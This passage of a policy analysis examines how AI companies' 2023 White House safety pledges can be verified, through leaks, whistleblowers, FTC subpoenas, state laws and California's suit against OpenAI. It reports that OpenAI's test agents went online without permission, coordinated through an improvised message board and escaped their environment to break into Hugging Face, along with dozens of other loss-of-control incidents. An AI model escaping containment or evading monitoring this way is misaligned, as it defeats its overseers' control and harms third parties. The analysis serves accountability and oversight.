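These accounts are much better evidence than a membership list, since they describe actual exchanges. However, they omit how many items were shared, which members contributed them, and how much time passed between a discovery and a warning. The statement that member firms shared information would be true even if two companies had supplied nearly all of it and the other four had mostly listened. The agreement is also voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share, so a member that contributed nothing might still be complying with both the agreement and the White House pledge.

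Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one without its developer's permission. Distillation can be a safety problem, because the copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But it also threatens the companies' profits, so they would have good reason to cooperate against it even without a pledge. It would be more impressive if a company had told its rivals about a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model, but the Forum's published accounts are too general to show whether any has.

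Ten of the 16 signatories are not members of the Forum, so they are not part of this exchange. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, notes that the Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members.

### Why companies keep this information confidential

The most obvious reason to keep shared risk information confidential is security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to people who want to misuse the models. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since a detailed warning about a new ability might reveal how they trained the model or what they plan to release.

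Competition law is a less obvious problem. Rivals that privately discuss their products risk accusations of collusion, even if the subject is safety. Just Security argues that this fear deters useful cooperation between AI companies, and that formal guidance from the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. It cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example. That is somewhat at odds with Bloomberg's report, though both could be right if the cooperation is recent or limited. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share and set up legal protections.

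Companies may also worry about what a government will do with information they volunteer. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, raised this concern with a House subcommittee in June 2026. He asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had given to agencies (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

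The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or legal liability. It distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must usually notify an authority after a defined event, and it advises governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger incident reporting. As an industry body, the Forum has an obvious interest in that advice. Its warning is probably still right, but the same protection would also benefit a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure.

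The 2023 pledge is hard to check partly because it does not define any event that a company must report. Even proof that a company withheld information would not settle whether it broke its promise. If a rule instead required companies to report every theft of model weights within a fixed time, an unreported theft would be a breach.

None of these reasons justifies withholding all the numbers. The Forum could publish how many weaknesses its members reported in a year and how quickly they passed them on, without describing any of them. Figures for each company would be more informative but riskier, because a company might pad its total with trivial findings, or withhold findings because a high total would make its models look unsafe.

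### What the government was told

Companies have said that they are giving information to the government. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024) covered such statements in November 2024, 16 months after the first pledges. Meserole testified that many leading developers had voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both accounts come from the industry, and neither is specific enough to show what any one company shared.

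Government agencies are better able to tell whether a company shared information with them, because they can check their own records. If a company claims that it warned the government in March about its model's hacking abilities, officials can look for the warning without needing a right to audit the company. A false claim to have shared something with the government is therefore one of the few breaches of the 2023 pledges that the government could detect by itself. If an agency published the dates and general subjects of companies' warnings, outsiders could check such claims too.

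A government can tell what companies shared with it only if it keeps good records. The Frontier Model Forum says voluntary exchanges with government may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful. An official who hears about a problem in a phone call may not write it down, and another agency may never learn of it. The government also can't confirm what companies tell each other, at least through the Forum. In May 2026, the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments.

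Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers' awareness of how fast AI's hacking abilities were improving had been "relatively low", but he also showed that the trend was publicly visible. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Policymakers could have anticipated this without private briefings, so their limited awareness is weak evidence that companies withheld information. It does suggest that whatever the companies shared had not reached many of the people who needed it.

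### How a government might detect what was withheld

An agency can test the model independently and compare the results with the company's warnings to narrow the gap between what the company found and what it told the agency.

Take a made-up case in which a company reports 20 flaws in a model. Government testers, working separately, find 15, and five of these are on the company's list. The company has therefore reported about a third of the flaws that the testers found. If that share holds for the model as a whole, it has about 60 flaws:

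20 ÷ (5/15) = 60

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

The agency now has reason to think that about 40 flaws are missing from the company's list. But it can't tell whether the company failed to find them or found them and hid them, because the list would be the same either way.

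Dates can be more revealing. If a system card published in June describes a dangerous ability that the company measured in February, and the agency heard nothing until the card came out, the agency knows that the company had the information for four months. This works only if the company eventually publishes the finding and accurately reports when it made it, so it can expose a delay but not a finding the company never discloses. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after the company's staff and board did.

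To find out what a company never disclosed, an inspector would have to compare its internal records with the warnings it sent, and ask why staff withheld anything. Withholding information might sometimes be justified, for example if the company fixed a flaw before anyone outside could exploit it.

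## What did journalists and insiders add?

Outsiders had no right to search a company's records, but some of the contents became public. Journalists asked companies what they had done, campaigners watched company websites for changes, and employees talked to reporters, regulators and Congress. The employees took the biggest risks and came closest to revealing the facts that scorecards cannot cover.

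### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the first pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep them. Six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but little on transparency or accountability.

It also asked outside experts for their views. One was Nonnecke, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*. Another was Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, who thought the companies had "some good practices towards their own products" but were nowhere near good enough at governance or protecting people's rights.

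The companies' replies were disclosures that a reporter could not verify without test logs to compare them with. An open question about progress also lets a company choose its best examples. Red-teaming and watermarking may have looked good partly because companies had work in those areas to show.

Journalists can get more useful answers by asking narrower questions. Meta, for example, admitted to Transformer that it did not specifically test for self-replication. Companies have little reason to invent such admissions, so these admissions deserve more weight than claims of success. Persistence also helps. It took journalists months to learn from Google when the UK institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

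### Watching companies' websites

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark had since said the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its transparency pages still reflected its work on the commitments, and that it would add a section showing where its actions matched them.

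Anthropic deleted its online list of the pledges about six weeks after President Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. This did not withdraw the pledges, which never required companies to keep such a list. The timing made it reasonable to wonder whether Anthropic was quietly dropping them, but it may only have been reorganising its site.

A company does not control archived copies of its web pages, so outsiders can use them to verify what it published and when, but not what it did. Anthropic could have kept or broken the promises on its page whether or not it left the page up.

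The Midas Project's discovery was still useful because it prompted Anthropic to say publicly that it considered itself bound by the pledges even under a new president who had not asked for them. Wang and colleagues would have given no points for this statement of intent, but it would make a later retreat harder to deny.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees know much more than outsiders can learn from web pages, but for some time OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason not to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that these terms existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and said the equity he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

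OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from them.

A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, so the lack of public criticism from former OpenAI staff during the first ten months of the pledges was very poor evidence that the company was keeping them.

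In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names. They argued that AI companies hold important information about risks but have only weak obligations to share it with governments, which leaves employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account. They asked companies to:

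- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The employees also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company that skips a test it promised the White House in 2023 has not necessarily broken any law, so an employee who reports it may not legally count as a whistleblower.

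The following month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

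If the complaint's allegations were true, employees who knew about a broken pledge had reason to fear telling the government as well as the press, although the complaint did not concern red-teaming or security.

### Testimony to Congress

In September 2024 William Saunders, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had gone for long periods with security weaknesses. He said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have used them to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

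Saunders's testimony is some of the best public evidence about weight security at any signatory. He had worked inside the company, he described a specific weakness, and lying to Congress is a crime. But his testimony does not show that OpenAI broke its pledge to protect weights. He did not say when the weakness existed, and some or all of those periods may have come before OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023. The pledge also did not cover GPT-4, which was already on the market.

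David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told the same hearing that the White House pledges were positive steps but not enough. He gave the example of Facebook, which in 2018 tried to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, leaving an opening that TikTok filled. This is a good argument that companies that voluntarily restrain themselves lose out to competitors, but it doesn't depend on inside knowledge, and it isn't evidence of whether any company kept a pledge.

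The most widely read insider warning so far may well be justified, but it is also too general to test against the pledges. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because, he said, the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The speaker of New York City Council then asked him to testify as the council considered AI safeguards, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

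### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Leaked documents can be much more specific. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their testing environment during tests of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two employees had told top executives, months before the break-in, that they worried OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

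The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视*, summarised the story at length and included a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. In it, he did not dispute the emails. He said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster and said that it had slowed some AI development to make changes.

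OpenAI had already admitted, in a technical report published in August, that it had missed or not acted on some warning signs (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

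According to the Times, the emails showed that executives pressed ahead because they put the release date first, even though people had told them that monitoring was inadequate. A reader of OpenAI's report alone might conclude that busy staff had misjudged confusing signals. Companies rarely publish internal exchanges like these, so a scorecard based on public documents would miss them.

It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. The June alert worked, but staff let the evaluation continue. Stronger monitoring might have produced a more alarming alert, or the same people might have made the same decision.

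The emails also do not prove that OpenAI broke a 2023 pledge. The companies did not promise to monitor their tests to any particular standard, and the break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, which was part of the red-teaming pledge.

Hindsight is another problem. Employees at a large company raise many concerns, and managers reject some of them for good reasons. Reporters are much more likely to hear about and publish a rejected warning if a disaster follows. Readers do not see the warnings that came to nothing, or most of those that executives acted on. OpenAI did listen in one case after the break-in. The day before the Times published its story, the company announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

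### How OpenAI treated people who reported flaws

The Times also gave rare evidence of what OpenAI does when outsiders report flaws, which the published terms of a bug bounty do not show.

In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One of them said the flaw could have given him full access to employees' Slack conversations. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and in a message that the Times saw, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

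In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could let an attacker on a compromised device read all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report sat in OpenAI's official bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw. Pusateri said the company acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report.

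OpenAI kept the pledge in both cases, at least as the White House worded it, because the text sets no deadline for responding and no minimum reward. But a researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer, and two cases are too few to tell how often that happens.

### How much a leak can establish

A leak can be strong evidence about a particular event, especially when reporters have seen the documents. But leaked cases aren't a representative sample, so they are poor evidence of how well companies behave in general.

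Most of the important leaks about the pledges concern OpenAI, including the account of GPT-4o's compressed testing. Counting leaks is not a way to compare the companies, because OpenAI may have behaved worse than its rivals or may have had more unhappy staff and more reporters calling them. Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI's security measures seemed terrible, but that other AI companies were not much better.

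A simple calculation shows why silence is so hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 employees know about a broken promise, and that each independently has a 2% chance of telling a reporter in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If 200 employees know, the chance rises to about 98%. A company could therefore stay out of the news because it kept its promises, because its staff are loyal or frightened, or because few of them knew. This problem is worse for the weight-security pledge, under which companies are supposed to limit who has access to the weights. A company that does this well will have fewer potential witnesses to any other failure to protect them.

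Leaks also come late. The exchanges about monitoring became public only after the break-in that the employees might have helped to prevent, and other complaints took years to come out. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, November 2026), a Reuters story, reported that some staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

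The staff thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the repository did not contain model weights. If so, the complaints could be accurate without showing that OpenAI broke its pledge to protect the weights. One source said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

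The Reuters story broadly fits the Times's account and Saunders's testimony, which makes all three more believable. But both news stories rely on anonymous sources, and some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, so readers cannot tell how many independent witnesses there are.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

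Fired OpenAI safety researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputed (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In an open letter, they warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a confidentiality rule because they are worried about safety, and a company can enforce the rule more eagerly against its critics. OpenAI also has a good reason to control sensitive information, because it promised the White House a programme against insider threats. Monitoring that catches thieves can also catch someone passing safety concerns to an outside expert. Outsiders cannot tell which account fits better without seeing what the three shared.

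The dismissals could make leaks less likely whoever is right. The calculation above assumes that employees decide independently, but everyone at a company hears about a dismissal at the same time. If a dismissal halved each person's chance of speaking from 2% to 1%, the chance of a leak from a group of 20 would fall from 33% to 18%.

### What whistleblower law protects

Some employees now have more legal protection than when the companies signed the pledges. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act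 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who found model weights on a colleague's laptop might not qualify. They apply to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists or outside safety organisations. The staff who showed their emails to the Times could not rely on the act for that disclosure.

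Other laws help in some cases. The SEC's rules apply to concerns about possible violations of securities law, such as a company misleading investors about its security. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state or federal law. An employee could argue that a company illegally deceived the public by claiming to have kept a pledge it had broken. But they would have to make that argument after taking the risk of speaking, and the pledges are worded so vaguely that the company could easily reply that it had kept them.

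## Could legal powers force the evidence out?

A subpoena orders a company to hand over records, or its staff to answer questions under oath, so an investigator who can issue one does not have to wait for an employee to risk disclosing the information. Several US authorities could have sent subpoenas to the companies that signed the 2023 pledges. But the pledges gave these authorities no new powers, so each must rely on another law, which limits what it can ask. Much of what they collect may also stay confidential, so the government could learn whether a company kept its word without the public finding out.

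### How a broken promise can become deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it has to show that:

1. the company made a claim, or left out something it should have said;
2. the claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably;
3. it was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

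The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, a 2023 article from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that a public pledge is a claim of this kind. Senior figures from seven companies had affirmed the pledges at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had also brought many cases over voluntary promises, including some against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The article argued that at least two of the AI pledges, to test for the listed risks and to report what systems can and cannot do, were specific enough to enforce immediately.

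In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken its privacy promises, including those it made under Safe Harbor, when it launched its social network Buzz. Google settled and accepted independent privacy audits for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had violated that agreement. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that includes an audit right, which the 2023 pledges lacked.

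### Whether the pledges are too vague to enforce

Kelley Drye conceded in its article that the pledges left companies "wiggle room", but said that the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, who does not read it like a contracts lawyer.

This helps with some breaches more than others. Anyone who heard that a company would test its models for biological risks would expect it to run some tests, so a company that ran none would have misled people. But ordinary consumers have no expectation about how long the tests should last, so if a company spent two weeks on them, the FTC would struggle to show that "significant attention" had led anyone to expect two months.

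Materiality is a further problem for the pledge on weight security. People may well choose a chatbot because they think it is safe to use, but few are likely to ask how its developer stores the weights. The FTC presumes express claims are material, although a company can try to rebut this. Business customers who entrust a developer with their own secrets might also care more about weight security than the public does.

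Investigators would probably do better to target a company's later claim to have kept a pledge than the pledge itself. OpenAI, for example, said it had tested GPT-4o extensively to comply with the White House commitments. That statement was about the past, so investigators could ask for the test records and check the statement against them. A company can also make a firmer promise than the official one, as Inflection did on information sharing.

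Nonnecke argued that the pledges would also help the FTC because companies that tested their models and reported on them would produce extensive documents for the agency to examine. The pledges did not require companies to keep these documents, but a company with no record of a test it had advertised would be expected to explain why.

### Whether the FTC needed grounds to ask

US agencies need little justification to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency such as the FTC may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. It could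 have sent all 16 signatories a similar order about their pledges.

The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. The FTC has limited staff and many companies to watch, so it tends to act on complaints, news stories and visible harm. A skipped red-teaming exercise or poorly guarded model weights may lead to none of these. An agency that relies on such signs will therefore rarely investigate the pledges that are hardest to check from outside.

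### What the FTC has investigated

The FTC was already investigating OpenAI when the companies made the first pledges. On 13 July 2023, eight days before Biden's announcement, the Washington Post published a leaked 20-page FTC demand for records. The agency asked about OpenAI's data security and about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. The inquiry therefore could not have started as a check on whether OpenAI was keeping its pledges.

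In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation had begun that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other, unnamed AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

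The FTC's demands cover much of the evidence that outsiders have lacked. Safeguarding records could include test logs and access controls, and the FTC can ask executives who saw a result before a launch. It also requested marketing materials, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But public reporting doesn't tie the demands to the 2023 pledges. Axios described them as a response to recent incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC might discover a broken pledge, but it would have little reason to announce one unless it was part of a consumer protection case.

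### The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came much closer to the subject of the pledges. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. A company developing a sufficiently large model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its training activities and how it protected them;
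- who held the model's weights, and the physical and computer security measures protecting them;
- the results of its red-teaming, including tests for help with biological weapons, hacking, the use of software or tools to influence events, and self-replication.

Those tests cover most of the risks listed in the first pledge, but not bias and discrimination. The duty also applied to companies that had never signed a pledge.

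The order set the initial threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip at the time, would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the higher threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take 116 days.

Probably few models released while the order was in force used that much computing. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model when it came out in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold. Meta did not have to report that model's red-teaming results under the order, although it might have had to report on any larger model it was planning.

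In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report information, especially safety test results, to the Commerce Department. It did not publish the results. The act bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can be imprisoned for up to a year. Outsiders therefore could not learn which companies had reported or whether anyone had checked their reports.

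The government asked for less than the Defense Production Act allows. The act lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, which is close to a full audit right. The executive order required only reports, so companies still described their own tests and security. Using more of the act might have been legally risky, since critics already objected that Congress had not written it to supervise AI.

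In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order requiring them on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The legal duty to report on both red-teaming and weight security therefore lasted less than 15 months, and the federal government never told the public what it had learned.

The Trump administration has since moved back towards compulsion. In October 2026, Curi reported, its Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix the problems. The mandate may reveal failures sooner, but a company can neglect its red-teaming for years without having an incident to report.

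### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also protects some whistleblowers.

The law covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The table compares these duties with the pledges.

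| Pledge | What SB 53 requires of the largest developers | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Bias and discrimination; any minimum amount of testing |
| Information sharing | Report critical safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using models internally | Sharing with other companies |
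| Weight security | Describe in the framework how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Any minimum level of security |
| Bug bounties | Nothing | The whole pledge |
| Watermarking | Nothing; a separate state law deals with it | The whole pledge |
| Public reporting | Publish each new model's intended uses and any restrictions on them | Much of what the pledge says about limitations and risks to society |
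| Research on risks to society; AI for major problems | Nothing | Both pledges |

SB 53 adds a specific penalty for lying, which the 2023 pledges did not have. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general does not need to show that a statement affected what consumers bought. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

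This rule could apply to a company's claims about the pledges. If a developer announced today that it had kept its 2023 promise to test for biological weapons risks, but had run no such tests, it might violate SB 53. The law probably wouldn't cover a false claim about its bug bounty.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable, but a vague framework imposes only vague obligations. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must give a reason and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

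The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its most valuable weights to a foreign government and have no duty under this part of the law to report it if nobody was hurt. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state is to publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

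New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Those that fail to report or make false statements can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small compared with the largest AI companies' revenues, so a public finding that a company lied may be a stronger deterrent.

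Neither law requires routine inspections of companies. Much depends on how officials interpret the documents they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

Laws that compel disclosure may also face constitutional objections. Nonnecke warned in 2023 that a law forcing AI companies to make data and models public could violate their right to free speech. She cited *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which a court blocked a Maryland law requiring online platforms to disclose details of the political advertisements they carried. The case may not apply to safety records, which differ greatly from political advertising, but a company could still cite it to try to delay disclosure.

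### Whether these laws end the pledges

The pledges last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. If state laws count, a company could argue that its promises expired in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

That argument is weak for the pledges as a whole. SB 53 does not require bug bounties or research on bias, and it does not cover signatories whose models fall below its computing threshold. A company might have a stronger case if it took the pledges one at a time, since SB 53 clearly deals with weight security and with testing for catastrophic risks. But the clause refers to the commitments together, and the White House probably had federal rules in mind, since it was pressing Congress for legislation when it wrote them. The same dispute could arise over the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required adversarial testing and security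 measures for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Anthropic, at least, still intended to honour its promises after Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had overlapped with them.

If the pledges expired, past breaches would still count. Expiry would mainly affect claims about what a company is obliged to do now. On weight security, the change might favour the public, because California can penalise a false statement, while the White House could only complain about one. The loss would be greater on subjects such as bias testing, where the pledge would lapse and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

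### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and the testing that led to it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older bodies of law: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that testing dangerous models without proper controls is such an interference.

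The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, although prosecutors can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to base a claim on violations of other laws. Older law has the advantage of not limiting the state to catastrophic risks or to the few statements that SB 53 regulates.

The fraud argument is close to the one Kelley Drye made about the pledges. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate and did not follow its own policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute yet. If California wins, other authorities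 could use its case as a model for suing over safety promises, including pledges that a company has repeated to the public.

OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53's incident rules may not have required OpenAI to report most of the undisclosed incidents, because a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The rules also cover models that deceive their developers, but only when the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

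Getting the details has been harder. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, the complaint accused the company of stonewalling. It alleges that OpenAI had supplied only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, so a slow response doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding something. But if a state with subpoena power has trouble getting a list of incidents, officials relying on goodwill in 2023 would probably not have done better.

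The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, Xinhua reported. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

In a case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, California's courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation and set penalties of about $302 million. If a court counts each misleading statement that reached a customer, OpenAI could owe far more than it would for the incidents themselves.

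Other states can bring similar cases, since most have consumer protection laws much like the FTC's. Boone reported that at least eight had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. Those suits concern children's safety, dangerous advice and similar subjects, so they are unlikely to produce much evidence about red-teaming for weapons or how model weights are stored.

### Federal bills for mandatory review

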